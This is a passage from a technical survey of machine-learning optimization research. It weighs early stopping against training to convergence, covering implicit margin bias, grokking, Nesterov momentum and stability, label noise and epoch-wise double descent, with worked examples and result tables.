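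The training loss falls like 1/t, but the distance to the maximum-margin direction falls only like 1/log t. Ignoring constants, halving the distance reached after a thousand steps takes a million steps. The training loss falls a thousandfold over the same period, so training can look finished long before the direction has settled.

When there are more input features than examples, infinitely many directions separate the classes. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) notes that standard bounds guarantee good predictions for classifiers with a large margin, so approaching the largest possible margin is a reason to expect low test error. Soudry and colleagues looked for a similar effect in a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 without regularization.

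| Epoch | Training loss | Training error | Validation loss | Validation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.1 | 4% | 0.52 | 12.4% |
| 100 | 0.03 | 1.2% | 0.55 | 10.4% |
| 200 | 0.02 | 0.6% | 0.77 | 11.1% |
| 400 | 0.002 | 0.07% | 0.77 | 9.1% |
| 4,000 | 0.00003 | 0% | 1.18 | 8.9% |

The validation loss more than doubled while the validation error fell. In the linear theory, this happens whenever the maximum-margin solution misclassifies at least one validation example, because the loss on that example keeps growing with the length of the weight vector w. Someone watching only the validation loss would have stopped near epoch 50 and missed a gain of 3.5 percentage points in accuracy. But almost all of that gain came by epoch 400. The remaining 3,600 epochs corrected about 20 more images out of 10,000, which is weak evidence that a very long run justifies the extra computation.

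### Runs of any length

A limit that takes exponentially long to reach does not rule out overfitting along the way. Shamir (2020), in *Gradient Methods Never Overfit On Separable Data*, closed this gap. Suppose the inputs have length at most 1, and some direction separates the whole population, not only the sample, with margin γ. Then after training time t on n examples, the probability of misclassifying a new example is, up to constants and logarithms, at most

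1/(γ²t) + 1/(γ²n)

With γ = 0.1 and 100,000 examples, this bound is about 0.1 at t = 1,000 and 0.002 at t = 100,000. It keeps falling toward 0.001, which is essentially the best that any algorithm can guarantee from that many examples. The stability bound of Hardt and colleagues, by contrast, grows in proportion to t.

Shamir's proof begins with the fact that gradient flow on a convex loss never moves away from a point with lower empirical risk. A run from zero is therefore at most twice as long as any such point. If the current risk under the exponential loss is ε, the maximum-margin direction scaled to length log(1/ε)/γ has a risk no higher than that, so w has length at most 2·log(1/ε)/γ. Since the average loss is ε, at most a fraction p of the examples can have a loss above ε/p. Dividing by the length of w shows that all the others have a margin of at least

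(γ/2) · log(p/ε) / log(1/ε)

For ε = 0.000001 and p = 0.001, at least 99.9% of the training examples have a margin of γ/4 or more. That is enough for the standard margin bounds, even though w may still be far from the maximum-margin direction.

The theorem covers classification error but not the loss, which can rise, as it did in the CIFAR-10 run. It also assumes a population without label noise. With noisy labels, the population is no longer separable, even if the sample is, and the converged solution of logistic regression can fail badly.

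*Improved Learning Rates for Stochastic Optimization* (Li, Tang and Liu, 2021) reaches a similar conclusion for a different class of problems. It assumes that both the empirical and the population risk satisfy the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, under which the gradient can be small only where the risk is near its minimum. With suitably decreasing step sizes, its bounds on both the optimization error and the generalization error fall as SGD runs longer, so they give no reason to stop early. But the bounds require the number of examples to exceed a multiple of the number of parameters, and large networks usually have fewer examples than that. Without the condition, the paper's bound for Nesterov's method includes a term that grows during training, so stopping early helps again.

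### Longer runs on image networks

Experiments from 2016 and 2017 gave mixed support for training to the end. When Zhang and colleagues trained an Inception network on ImageNet with no explicit regularization, its test accuracy peaked at 63.2% but ended at 59.8%. With weight decay but no data augmentation, the drop was larger, from 72.6% to 67.2%. On CIFAR-10, they saw no potential benefit from early stopping.

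"Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization" called the ImageNet gain from early stopping only potential because it used the test set to find the best stopping point, which tends to exaggerate the benefit. Data augmentation mattered much more than stopping time. With augmentation and no other explicit regularizer, the final accuracy was 73.0%, about 13 points higher than without it.

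In *Train longer, generalize better*, Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry (2017) asked why large batches often do worse than small ones on repeated data, which earlier researchers had blamed on the batch size itself. Hoffer and colleagues pointed out that for a fixed number of epochs, a batch size of 4,096 gives 1/32 as many updates as a batch size of 128. They multiplied the step size by the square root of the ratio of batch sizes and computed the network's normalization statistics on small groups of images within each large batch. They then trained the large-batch network for as many updates as the small-batch one. The table gives validation accuracy.

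| Network and data | Small batch | Large batch | Adjusted steps and normalization | Equal number of updates as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet44, CIFAR-10 | 92.8% | 86.1% | 90.5% | 93.1% |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 92.3% | 84.1% | 91.5% | 93.0% |
| C3, CIFAR-100 | 61.3% | 51.5% | 57.5% | 63.2% |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 73.7% | 68.2% | 71.2% | 73.6% |

The difference essentially disappeared. Accuracy also benefited from a long phase at the initial high learning rate, even while the validation error seemed stuck, because the error fell sharply once the rate was lowered. This contradicts the common practice of lowering the rate as soon as validation results level off.

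The paper's title overstates the role of longer training, though. In five of the six small-image comparisons, the changes to step size and normalization closed more than half of the gap before the researchers added any updates. The extra updates required up to 32 times as many passes over the data, so the large batch no longer saved computation.

Later work on language models supports the narrower point that a run with too few updates ends up undertrained. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025), a large-batch run took 75% fewer steps than a small-batch run and ended with a higher loss. A third run, which increased the batch size during training, took 43% fewer steps than the small-batch run but ended with a slightly lower loss. *Beware of the Batch Size* (2026) fine-tuned language models on mathematics problems. Large batches did worse when the number of training examples was fixed, but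 when the number of updates was fixed at 200, they generally did better, up to a point, because they processed more data.

Too few training steps seem to hurt SGD more than Adam. *Is your batch size the problem?* (2025) reports that SGD's disadvantage shrinks as training goes on, and that SGD overtook Adam in the longest runs with small batches. None of these language-model results shows that an optimizer finds a better solution among those that fit the data, because the slower runs had learned less.

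### Grokking

The most dramatic case for training longer is grokking, in which a network fits its training set perfectly while predicting new examples no better than chance, then learns to predict them much later. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) reported this in *Grokking* on small datasets generated by a rule. In a typical task, modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, the network sees some of the sums and has to predict the rest. Accuracy on the unseen examples could rise from chance to 100% well after the network had overfitted, and smaller training sets needed more optimization.

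Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, explain the delay in grokking by the size of the weights. Plotted against weight size, the training loss is L-shaped and the test loss is U-shaped, so large weights can fit the sample, but only a middle range gives low test loss. A network that starts with large weights can therefore fit the sample early, but weight decay then takes a long time to shrink the weights into that range. Using this idea, they produced grokking on images, text and molecules, and eliminated it on the rule-based tasks. Grokking is therefore not inevitable, and its long delay can come from a poor choice of starting weights.

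*Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) fitted a power law to 297 runs that grokked. Halving the share of the data used for training roughly quadrupled the time to generalization, while a tenfold increase in weight decay cut it to less than a quarter. The fit explains about 73% of the variation in the logarithm of that time, so it is only a rough guide to a single run.

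Researchers disagree about whether weight decay is necessary for grokking. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) found that weight decay controls whether and when grokking occurs, and that generalization appears at a consistent weight norm. In the simplified mathematical model of *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026), weight decay changes the delay and the final accuracy but does not determine whether grokking happens. *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (2025) produced grokking with other penalties. With a penalty on the absolute values of the weights, their ordinary norm rose while the network generalized, so a falling norm cannot explain every case of grokking. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (Miller, O'Neill and Bui, 2023) also found grokking in linear regression and Gaussian processes, and induced it on rule-based tasks by adding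 input dimensions that contained spurious information.

Grokking is a strong argument against stopping as soon as training accuracy is perfect. It is weaker evidence for convergence without regularization, because most of the networks that showed it used a penalty or weight decay. *A Theoretical Analysis of Generalization Dynamics in Neural Networks under Gradient Descent* (2026) describes how a network trained this way can have a small training loss and a small penalized objective but still need much longer to smooth its predictions. This agrees with Stark and Steinberger's result that, for least squares with a well-chosen penalty, it is best to keep training.

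### Whether the optimizer's preference explains generalization

*Can Implicit Bias Explain Generalization?* (Dauber, Feder and colleagues, 2020) showed that hidden regularizers do not, in general, explain why optimizers generalize on convex problems. Under that explanation, which the minimum-norm and maximum-margin results suggest, every optimizer has a hidden regularizer and generalizes because it finds the solution with the lowest penalty.

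Their basic example has two parameters and a half-line of minimizers, the points (a, 1) with a ≥ 0. The minimizer nearest the origin is (0, 1). The loss at w is the smallest value of ½(u₁² + u₁u₂ + u₂²), where u is the displacement of w from a point on the half-line. At the origin the negative gradient is (½, 1), so gradient descent from there moves right as well as up. With very small steps, it ends near (0.19, 1) rather than at the nearest minimizer.

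The difference in length is tiny, but the example rules out a class of regularizers. If the loss is the ordinary squared distance to a line through the same points, gradient descent from the origin goes straight to (0, 1). A regularizer that always prefers a single point on a line of equally good solutions cannot favor (0, 1) in one problem and (0.19, 1) in the other. Dauber and colleagues extended this result to every reasonable regularizer that stays the same across problems.

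They then allowed the regularizer to depend on the data distribution. For cases where the number of parameters is at least comparable to the number of examples, they constructed a problem on which SGD has its usual learning guarantee, but no regularizer can explain why it learns. For any regularizer, the set of solutions that match SGD's in both empirical risk and penalty is very large, and so varied that, on some other learning problem, picking any member that fits the sample could lead to overfitting. Knowing only that SGD's solution is in this set is therefore not enough to show that it generalizes.

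One reply is that this standard is severe, because it requires the penalty alone to guarantee good predictions on every convex problem. Dauber and colleagues acknowledge that on a specific problem, with the right regularizer, all the competing solutions might generalize. *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* (2021) gives a guarantee for one such problem, linear regression with noisy labels. Under conditions on the inputs similar to those of Bartlett and colleagues, a bound on the norm is enough to show that the interpolating model with the smallest norm predicts nearly as well as possible.

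The objection also concerns SGD that uses each example once, but the argument from fresh data already gives another explanation for that method's success. The case for convergence is about long runs on a fixed sample, and general convex problems give it little support. Amir and colleagues proved that full-batch gradient descent from zero can reach a solution to such a problem that predicts badly. A preference for small or wide-margin solutions helps only when the data suit it, for instance when many weak directions can absorb the noise or a wide margin separates the whole population.

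## Whether acceleration improves accuracy or only saves steps

Adding momentum to gradient descent doesn't change the model, the data or the loss, so it is a clean test of whether speed affects accuracy. On smooth convex losses, the optimization error of gradient descent is of order 1/T after T steps. Nesterov's method lowers this to order 1/T² if the momentum β rises toward 1 during training, for example as (k − 1)/(k + 2) at step k. Ignoring constants, the error after 100 steps is 0.0001 instead of 0.01.

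### The price of converging faster

Chen and colleagues proved that this speed costs stability. Together, the optimization error and the instability limit the expected excess risk, but no learning method has a low excess risk on every problem. The *minimax risk* is the excess risk that even the best method must accept on the hardest problem in a class. For smooth convex losses on a bounded set of parameters, it is at least c/√n for some constant c. So for every number of steps T and sample size n,

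worst-case instability + worst-case optimization error ≥ c/√n

Suppose Nesterov's method has optimization error 1/T² and instability s(T)/n, where s depends on the number of steps. At the sample size n = c²T⁴/4, the right-hand side equals 2/T², so the instability must be at least 1/T² and s(T) must be at least c²T²/4. The same argument for an optimization error of 1/T only requires s(T) to grow in proportion to T. A method that converges faster in the worst case therefore has to be less stable in the worst case, although it may be just as stable on a particular dataset.

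Chen and colleagues showed that the stability bound for SGD, 2ηL²T/n (where L is the maximum gradient length), also holds for full-batch gradient descent. For Nesterov's method on quadratic losses, their bound is 4ηL²T²/n. T is squared because momentum builds up over the steps. If the gradient stays constant for 100 steps, gradient descent moves 100 times the length of its first step, while Nesterov's method moves about 1,300 times that length. When two training samples differ in one example, the small difference between their gradients builds up in the same way.

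Heavy ball with a fixed β behaves more like gradient descent. Its instability bound on quadratics is of order T/n, and its guaranteed optimization error is of order 1/T, so momentum changes only the constants. Chen and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained logistic regression on 500 cases from a breast cancer dataset and changed one case at a time. The distance between the models trained with and without the change grew in proportion to T for gradient descent and heavy ball, and to T² for Nesterov's method.

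### A hundred steps or ten

Ignoring constants, the guarantees for quadratic losses after T steps on n training examples are 1/T + T/n for gradient descent and 1/T² + T²/n for Nesterov's method. With 10,000 examples, the guarantee is smallest after 100 steps of gradient descent or 10 steps of Nesterov's method, and its value is 0.02 in both cases, still ignoring constants.

| Steps | Gradient descent | Nesterov |
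|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.201 | 0.043 |
| 10 | 0.101 | 0.020 |
| 30 | 0.036 | 0.091 |
| 100 | 0.020 | 1.000 |
| 300 | 0.033 | 9.000 |

For n = 10,000, gradient descent has its best guarantee at T = √n, or 100 steps, and Nesterov's method at T = n^(1/4), or 10 steps. The best value is 2/√n = 0.02 for both, because Nesterov's method has the same guarantee after T steps as gradient descent has after T². Nesterov's method therefore reaches this value in fewer steps but cannot go below it.

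Pagliana and Rosasco (2019), in *Implicit Regularization of Accelerated Methods in Hilbert Spaces*, proved these bounds directly for the excess risk of least squares, including kernel regression. Like Yao and colleagues, they compared the actual run with an ideal one that descends the population risk. Acceleration makes the ideal run approach the target faster, which lowers the bias, but it also makes the actual run drift away from the ideal one faster, which raises the variance. Acceleration could not have improved the final rate of 1/√n, which is the best possible under their basic assumptions.

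The tie persists on easier problems. If the variances of the input directions fall like 1/i², for instance, gradient descent should stop after about n^(2/3) steps and an accelerated method after about n^(1/3). For 10,000 examples, that is roughly 460 steps or 22, and both errors are of order 0.002. (The heavy-ball method in this analysis changes its step size and momentum at every step, which is why it accelerates when the fixed-β version does not.)

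Gradient descent may have an advantage when the target lies almost entirely in the high-variance directions. Its guarantee keeps improving as the target becomes more concentrated there, whereas heavy ball's guarantee stops improving at a level that depends on the method's settings. Pagliana and Rosasco could not determine whether Nesterov's method has a similar limit. In their simulations with 100 examples, the accelerated methods took fewer steps but were no more accurate, and gradient descent performed about as well as the accelerated methods on the easiest problem. Tests on one real regression dataset also agreed with the theory.

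### Which directions momentum speeds up

Sheng and Ali (2022), in *Accelerated Gradient Flow*, derived the spectral filter of Nesterov's method for very small steps. After k steps of size η, the fraction fitted in a direction of variance s is

1 − 2J₁(x)/x, where x = k√(ηs)

Here J₁ is a Bessel function, which oscillates with slowly shrinking amplitude. For small x the fraction is about x²/8, or ηsk²/8, while gradient descent fits about ηsk. If ηs is 0.0001, gradient descent fits 1% of the direction in 100 steps and Nesterov's method fits 12%. Acceleration therefore helps most in low-variance directions that carry signal. But the noise in the fitted coefficient is also largest in low-variance directions, and Nesterov's method fits it as quickly as the signal.

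Momentum can slow the fit in high-variance directions. Under gradient descent, the unfitted part shrinks exponentially, but under Nesterov's method in the small-step limit, it shrinks only like x^(−3/2). Nesterov's method also overshoots, reaching 113% of the empirical risk minimizer's coefficient near x = 5 before swinging back below 100%. The excess risk can therefore rise and fall several times during one run, so Sheng and Ali advise care with early stopping.

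They also showed that optimally stopped Nesterov flow has at most 1.5991 times the risk of optimally tuned ridge regression, where risk measures error in the coefficients, averaged over true coefficients that favor no direction. For plain gradient flow, they lowered the corresponding factor from 1.22 to 1.0786. Both factors are upper bounds, so the larger one does not show that Nesterov's method is less accurate. The Nesterov bound holds only at the best stopping time. If one matches the methods by λ = 1/t² along the whole path, where t = k√η, the bias of Nesterov flow can exceed that of ridge by an arbitrarily large factor.

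Wang, Zhou and Fu (2022), in *The Implicit Regularization of Momentum Gradient Descent with Early Stopping*, claimed a stronger result for heavy ball, that its risk is at most 1.54 times that of ridge at every stopping time. That claim does not hold for ordinary heavy ball. Their equation contains a friction term, which slows the motion and must exceed twice the square root of the largest variance. With variances 1 and 0.01 and a friction of 2.1, the flow still leaves 62% of the weaker direction unfitted at time 100, while the inequality behind the theorem allows at most 2.4%. The inequality holds if each direction has its own friction, equal to 2√s, where s is the variance in that direction, but ordinary heavy ball uses one value for all directions.

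### When the curvature changes

Chen and colleagues conjectured that the T²/n stability bound for Nesterov's method extends from quadratics to all smooth convex losses. *Algorithmic Instabilities of Accelerated Gradient Descent* (Attia and Koren, 2021) disproved this with a one-parameter loss shaped like a long downhill slope with short curved stretches. Two runs start a tiny distance apart. On the straight stretches they have the same gradient, so the run with more momentum pulls ahead. At a curved stretch, the run behind has the steeper gradient, gains more momentum and later overtakes by a wider margin. With the largest permitted step size, the distance between the runs at least triples about every ten steps.

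A quadratic has the same curvature everywhere, so it cannot produce this effect. For general smooth convex losses, the worst-case instability with acceleration grows exponentially, and the bound stops being informative after on the order of log n steps. With 100 million examples, ignoring constants, that is about 200 steps, compared with 10,000 under the quadratic bound. The instability of plain gradient descent grows only in proportion to the number of steps T on all these losses.

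The construction uses a specially chosen pair of samples, so it does not show that Nesterov's method predicts badly. It does rule out using uniform stability to prove in general that an accelerated run of n^(1/4) steps is as accurate as a longer run of gradient descent, because for large enough n even n^(1/4) steps are too many for uniform stability.

People usually combine momentum with random batches and often keep β fixed. Lei and colleagues analyzed this case for smooth convex losses in 2026, averaging the instability over samples instead of taking the worst pair. Momentum worsens their stability bound by a factor of at most 1/(1 − β)^(3/2), which is about 32 for β = 0.9 and 1,000 for β = 0.99. The bound also depends on the training losses along the run, so fitting the data quickly can offset part of the increase.

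With a suitable step size, heavy ball and Nesterov momentum both provably reach an excess risk of order 1/√n on n training examples, as plain SGD does. This weakens the conjecture that momentum harms generalization, at least for convex losses and a fixed momentum parameter β. But the guarantee requires at least on the order of n/(1 − β) steps. For 10,000 examples, ignoring constants, that means 10,000 steps without momentum and 100,000 with β = 0.9, so the theorem gives no evidence that momentum saves steps.

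Lei and colleagues explain that their result is compatible with the exponential instability because they average over samples and study random gradients, whereas Attia and Koren use the gradient of the whole sample. The 1/T² convergence rate depends on exact gradients because momentum accumulates gradient errors, so this best-known benefit of acceleration does not automatically carry over to SGD.

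Li and Daescu (2026), in *A Unified Lyapunov-IQC Framework for Uniform Stability*, used methods from control theory to bound the instability of Nesterov's method on quadratics whose curvature is at least some positive constant in every direction. Their bound, of order 1/√n, is weaker than the 1/n bound of Chen and colleagues. The main advantage of their approach is that a computer can search for stability certificates, which may help with more complicated optimizers.

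### Changing the optimizer without changing the stopping time

The two-direction example from the case for early stopping, with variances 1 and 0.01, shows how much the stopping time matters. The table gives the excess risk for two values of the weak coefficient. Both methods use a step size of 0.5, and Nesterov's uses momentum (k − 1)/(k + 2).

| Steps | Gradient descent, weak coefficient 0.5 | Nesterov, weak coefficient 0.5 | Gradient descent, weak coefficient 10 | Nesterov, weak coefficient 10 |
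|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.0122 | 0.0120 | 0.862 | 0.659 |
| 44 | 0.0120 | 0.0171 | 0.654 | 0.043 |
| 53 | 0.0120 | 0.0198 | 0.598 | 0.0199 |
| 72 | 0.0121 | 0.0224 | 0.497 | 0.0345 |
| 920 | 0.0198 | 0.0200 | 0.0199 | 0.0200 |

When the weak coefficient is 0.5, gradient descent reaches its lowest excess risk after 44 steps and Nesterov's method after 16, and that minimum is 0.0120 for both. Running Nesterov's method for 44 steps instead gives an excess risk of 0.0171, over 40% higher. By step 72, it has overshot the weak coefficient of the empirical risk minimizer by 11%, and its model is worse than the converged one.

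When the weak coefficient is 10, the excess risk after 53 steps is 0.0199 with momentum and 0.598 with gradient descent. Gradient descent also reaches 0.0199, but it needs about 920 steps. In both problems the two methods have the same best risk to the precision shown, so the gap at a fixed step count reflects how far training has progressed rather than how accurate each method can become. Still, if the computing budget allows only 53 steps, momentum gives a much better model.

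Nesterov's method also leaves less room for error in choosing when to stop. Under the rough guarantees for 10,000 examples, gradient descent stays within twice its best value from step 27 to step 373, while Nesterov's method does so only from step 6 to step 19. Checking the validation loss every 50 steps would be frequent enough for gradient descent but would miss this range for Nesterov's method.

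Chen and colleagues found both outcomes in simulated logistic regression with 2,000 examples. With 20 features, optimization error accounted for most of the test error, so reducing it mattered most. With 200 features, the gap between the test and training errors of Nesterov's method widened, and they concluded that the accelerated run should stop early.

As with SGD, a ridge penalty makes the stopping time matter much less. Chen and colleagues bound the stability of gradient descent and, on quadratics, of Nesterov's method. If the curvature is at least α in every direction, both bounds level off at 4L²/(αn). When the largest curvature is 100 times the smallest, this takes roughly 100 steps for gradient descent and roughly 10 for Nesterov's method. Further steps hardly change either bound but keep reducing the optimization error.

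Unpenalized least squares also gives no reason to prefer either method at convergence, since momentum does not change the end point.

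## Whether fitting noisy labels does harm

A large enough model, trained for long enough, will fit the wrong labels in its training sample as well as the right ones. The usual reason for stopping before then is that models learn shared structure early in training and fit noise late. A pattern common to thousands of examples contributes to all their gradients in the same direction, while a wrong label affects the gradient of only one example.

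In linear regression, this order gives each direction its own best stopping time. Setting the fitted fraction 1 − exp(−st) equal to the best fraction, s·w°²/(s·w°² + σ²/n), gives

t = (1/s) · log(1 + n·s·w°²/σ²)

In the first two-direction example, the best stopping time is 4.6 for the strong direction and 22 for the weak one. It depends only logarithmically on the noise, so cutting the noise tenfold raises the strong direction's best stopping time from 4.6 to 6.9. Advani and Saxe (2017), in *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*, argued that the best stopping time of a whole model grows in roughly the same way.

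They also showed that the harm from training too long depends on the size of the model. By their formulas for random inputs, fitting all the noise adds σ² to the excess risk when there are twice as many examples as parameters, 10σ² when there are 10% more, an unlimited amount when the numbers are equal, and only σ² again when there are half as many. When the two numbers are close, the sample hardly varies in some directions, and fitting adds the most noise there. With many more parameters than examples, training doesn't change the weights in the surplus directions, and the sample varies appreciably in the rest. Advani and Saxe saw the same pattern in simulations of nonlinear networks, where overtraining was worst at intermediate sizes.

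### Where interpolation provably loses

*Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) studies linear classifiers with more features than examples. The true model gives an input x the label +1 with probability 1/(1 + exp(−w°·x)), so the labels are random even when w° is known. With so many features, some w classifies every training example correctly, but no w can do so for the whole population.

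Because the sample is separable, w grows without limit during training, and the predicted probabilities approach zero or one. For an input whose label is +1 in 70% of cases, the model eventually predicts almost 100% or almost 0%. The population risk therefore goes to infinity, and the error in the probabilities stays above a positive constant however large the sample is. But if training stops at a suitable time, the excess risk and the error in the probabilities both go to zero as the sample grows, for every problem of this kind.

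Wu and colleagues also compared the share of wrong predictions, which depends on the direction of w but not its length. If the signal lies in a few directions and the number of features is of order n log n, every classifier that fits all the training labels has an excess error of at least order 1/√(log n). Halving this bound takes n⁴ examples instead of n, for instance a trillion instead of a thousand. For stopped gradient descent, the number of examples needed grows only as a power of one over the target excess error.

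Wu and colleagues trained a model by gradient descent on 1,000 examples with 2,000 features. The i-th feature had variance 1/i², and the true coefficients were 1 for the first 100 features and 0 for the rest. The labels are so noisy that even the true model gets about 29% of new examples wrong. Excess risk and excess error both became small partway through training, then grew as gradient descent began to fit every label.

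*Minimax Optimal Early-Stopped Gradient Descent for Gaussian Mixture Classification* (Buna, Liu and Rebeschini, 2026) shows that early stopping can also be the best possible strategy when inputs cluster around two opposite centers, one for each class, and a fixed fraction of the labels is flipped at random. If the variances fall off quickly and without abrupt gaps, stopped gradient descent reaches the lowest worst-case excess error that any method can guarantee, up to constants. For variances that fall like 1/i², that error is of order n^(−2/3), while an interpolating classifier with about n log n features has an excess error of at least order 1/log n. Ignoring constants, with 10,000 examples these rates are 0.002 for stopped gradient descent and at least 0.11 for interpolation. In a simulation with 972 examples, 3,888 features and 10% flipped labels, the excess error again fell and then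 rose during training.

The bound on interpolation is of order n/d, where d is the number of features. It is large when d is a modest multiple of n, but only 1/n when d = n², so benign overfitting is still possible there. Both papers also use the true coefficients to choose the stopping time. Buna and colleagues, for example, stop when w first becomes four times as long as the ideal classifier. The theorems in both papers therefore show that a good stopping time exists, but not how a user could find it.

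### Networks that fit every random label

Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, found almost no harm from fitting noise in large image networks. Their training set contained 2,800 cats and 2,800 dogs from CIFAR-10, all correctly labeled, and 1,400 automobiles, each labeled "cat" or "dog" by a coin flip. They tracked the error on 2,000 new images of cats and dogs and the fraction of training automobiles that the network had not yet fitted.

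The networks had several designs, with about 1, 10 and 100 parameters per image, and were trained for 1,500 epochs without weight decay or data augmentation. Models with a fixed random first layer, and small or shallow networks, had rising test error as they fitted the randomly labelled automobiles, which is what the usual account predicts. The larger and deeper convolutional and residual networks reached their lowest test error only after fitting every random label, and their test error hardly rose afterwards.

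The pattern held when they switched to cross-entropy loss with augmentation and a decaying learning rate, and when they changed the optimizer or the batch size. In one set of runs, they varied the share of random labels from 0 to 80%. The final test error differed widely between these runs, partly because more random labels left fewer correct ones to learn from. But in each run it was close to the lowest test error reached during training, so stopping earlier would have recovered little of the lost accuracy.

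Automobiles look different from cats and dogs, so a network might fit random labels on them without disturbing the rest of what it has learned. To check this, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová put the random labels on cats and dogs instead. At the two larger sizes, the deeper networks still reached their best average test error after fitting all the random labels, though some then got visibly worse. The experiments are limited to small images in two classes. After 1,500 epochs, the networks classified every training image as labeled, but the squared training loss was still above zero, so they had not fully converged.

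### A penalty built into the kernel

Boncoraglio and Zdeborová solved a simpler problem exactly to find out whether interpolation can be the best place to stop training. A fraction ε of the labels are set by coin flips, and the rest follow a linear rule, the sign of w°·x. A kernel method learns from these labels by gradient flow on the squared loss. When the sample size and the input dimension are both large, the kernel behaves like the sum of two parts. The linear part, of strength μ₁², can learn the rule. The other part, of strength μ₂², lets the model fit a random label by adjusting its output at that training input with almost no effect elsewhere.

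At convergence the model fits every training label, but its predictions on new inputs have the spectral filter

s/(s + b), where b = μ₂²/μ₁²

This is the filter of ridge regression with penalty b, although the objective contains no penalty. The ideal penalty is

b* = π/(2(1 − ε)²) − 1

which is 0.94 with 10% random labels, 1.45 with 20% and 5.28 with 50%. Whether early stopping helps depends only on how b compares with b*.

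If b is smaller than b*, the built-in penalty is too weak, and test error falls and then rises, so the best model appears at a finite time. If b is larger than b*, test error falls until convergence, but a different kernel would have ended with a lower error. If b equals b*, training to convergence gives the lowest test error of any kernel in the family at any stopping time. This matches Stark and Steinberger's result for an explicit ridge penalty at or above its best level.

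The boundary does not depend on the number of examples per input dimension or on the size of the starting weights. Missing the best stopping time can make little difference, though. For a kernel with b = 1.89, stopping helps only when more than 26% of the labels are random, and Boncoraglio and Zdeborová's map of this case marks benefits of 0.1 to 0.4 percentage points. When b is too small, adding the missing amount as an explicit ridge penalty reaches the optimum exactly, while stopping at the best time falls slightly short.

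The theory does not explain the deep networks. It uses a fixed kernel, whereas a network learns its own features, and nobody has shown that large networks reach this kind of favorable balance or why depth would help them reach it. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová cite earlier analyses of shallow networks that do learn features, in which fitting the noisy labels eventually made predictions worse. When they ran kernel methods on the CIFAR-10 images, early stopping clearly helped some kernels and hardly helped others, but the kernels it hardly helped were not always accurate.

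### How both sets of results can be true

The worst failure in noisy logistic regression, infinite population risk, concerns the loss and the predicted probabilities. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová measured classification error, which does not change when a network becomes more confident in the same answers. In their cross-entropy runs, the training loss kept falling after the network had fitted every label, so its confidence kept growing. A user who needs reliable probabilities could therefore have reason to stop a run even when its classification error is not rising.

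Fitting noisy labels can also increase classification error. Theorems on interpolating classifiers prove this, but only for linear models with a limited number of spare directions. With 1,000 examples, n log n is about 6,900 features, or seven per example. With so few directions, fitting one wrong label also changes predictions on other inputs. The second part of the kernel in the solvable model has no such limit and can fit each random label almost separately. Large networks may also have enough spare directions to do this, but parameter count alone does not guarantee it, since shallow networks with 100 parameters per image still got worse.

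The noise also differs between the two settings. In the logistic model, every label is uncertain, especially near the boundary between the classes, where a wrong label is hardest to tell from a right one. In the main CIFAR-10 experiment, only automobiles have noisy labels, and the test set has no label noise. The runs with randomly labeled cats and dogs are closer to the logistic model, and some deep networks did show a late rise in those runs.

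### When test error falls twice

With noisy labels, test error sometimes falls, rises and then falls again during a single run. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues named this epoch-wise double descent in *Deep Double Descent* (2019). They trained ResNet-18 networks of different widths on CIFAR-10 with 20% of the labels wrong, for up to 4,000 epochs. The test error of the smallest networks fell throughout. In medium-sized networks, which could only just fit the training set, the error followed the classical U shape, so they did best when stopped early. In large networks, the error rose as the network approached a perfect fit, then fell again. With 10% label noise, the error of large networks could end below its first minimum.

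Nakkiran and colleagues explain this with *effective model complexity*, the largest number of examples that a training procedure can fit almost perfectly. Longer training raises this number. Test error peaks when the number is close to the actual sample size, because the model can then only just fit the data and has to distort its predictions to do so. They concluded from this that early stopping helps only in a relatively narrow range of model sizes.

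Heckel and Yilmaz (2020), in *Early Stopping in Deep Networks*, proposed a different cause. In linear regression, each feature adds a U-shaped curve to the excess risk, with its minimum at that feature's best stopping time. If one feature has a much larger variance than another, their minima lie far apart, and the sum of the curves can fall, rise and fall again. This can happen even with far fewer parameters than examples, so it doesn't require a model that is only just able to fit the training data.

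Their example has two features with standard deviations 1 and 0.15, true coefficients 1.5 and 10, and a step size of 0.05. Both features carry the same amount of signal, but gradient descent learns the second about 44 times more slowly. The table applies their formula at three noise levels. Its last column gives the best result reached when the slow feature's step size is about 44 times larger, which makes both minima occur at the same time.

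| Noise, σ²/n | First minimum | Peak | Second minimum | Converged | Best with equal speeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | none | none | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| 1.5 | 3.06 | 3.35 | 2.40 | 3.00 | 1.80 |
| 3 | 3.48 | 4.81 | 4.29 | 6.00 | 2.57 |

At the lowest noise level there is a single minimum, shown in the fourth column. At the middle level, stopping at the first minimum would miss a much better model later on. At the highest level, the first minimum is the better one. *When and how epochwise double descent happens* (2021) reports the same sequence in experiments and in a different linear model. It finds that double descent needs a critical amount of noise, whereas effective model complexity would predict it at every noise level. Above a second critical level, double descent still occurs, but stopping early gives the better model.

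The last column is also relevant to optimizer speed. At the middle noise level, equal speeds lower the best excess risk from 2.40 to 1.80, and training reaches it at step 18 instead of step 814. In the earlier two-direction problems, momentum reached the same best risk as gradient descent, only sooner. Speeding up the slow feature relative to the fast one improves the best model, because a single stopping time now suits both. This works here because the slow feature carries as much signal as the fast one. If the slow feature carried mostly noise, the larger step size would do harm.

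Heckel and Yilmaz found similar differences in learning speed between the layers of real networks. In a five-layer convolutional network, the convolutional layers learned faster than the final layer, while in ResNet-18 the later layers learned faster than the early ones. Adjusting the step sizes of individual layers removed the double descent in both networks and significantly improved the early-stopped models.

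Different learning speeds may not fully explain double descent in networks, whose features change during training. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) reports that a network's internal features deteriorated while its test accuracy was falling, and that noisy labels dominated the updates to its output layer while accuracy recovered. Both effects and the double descent disappeared when the labels were clean.

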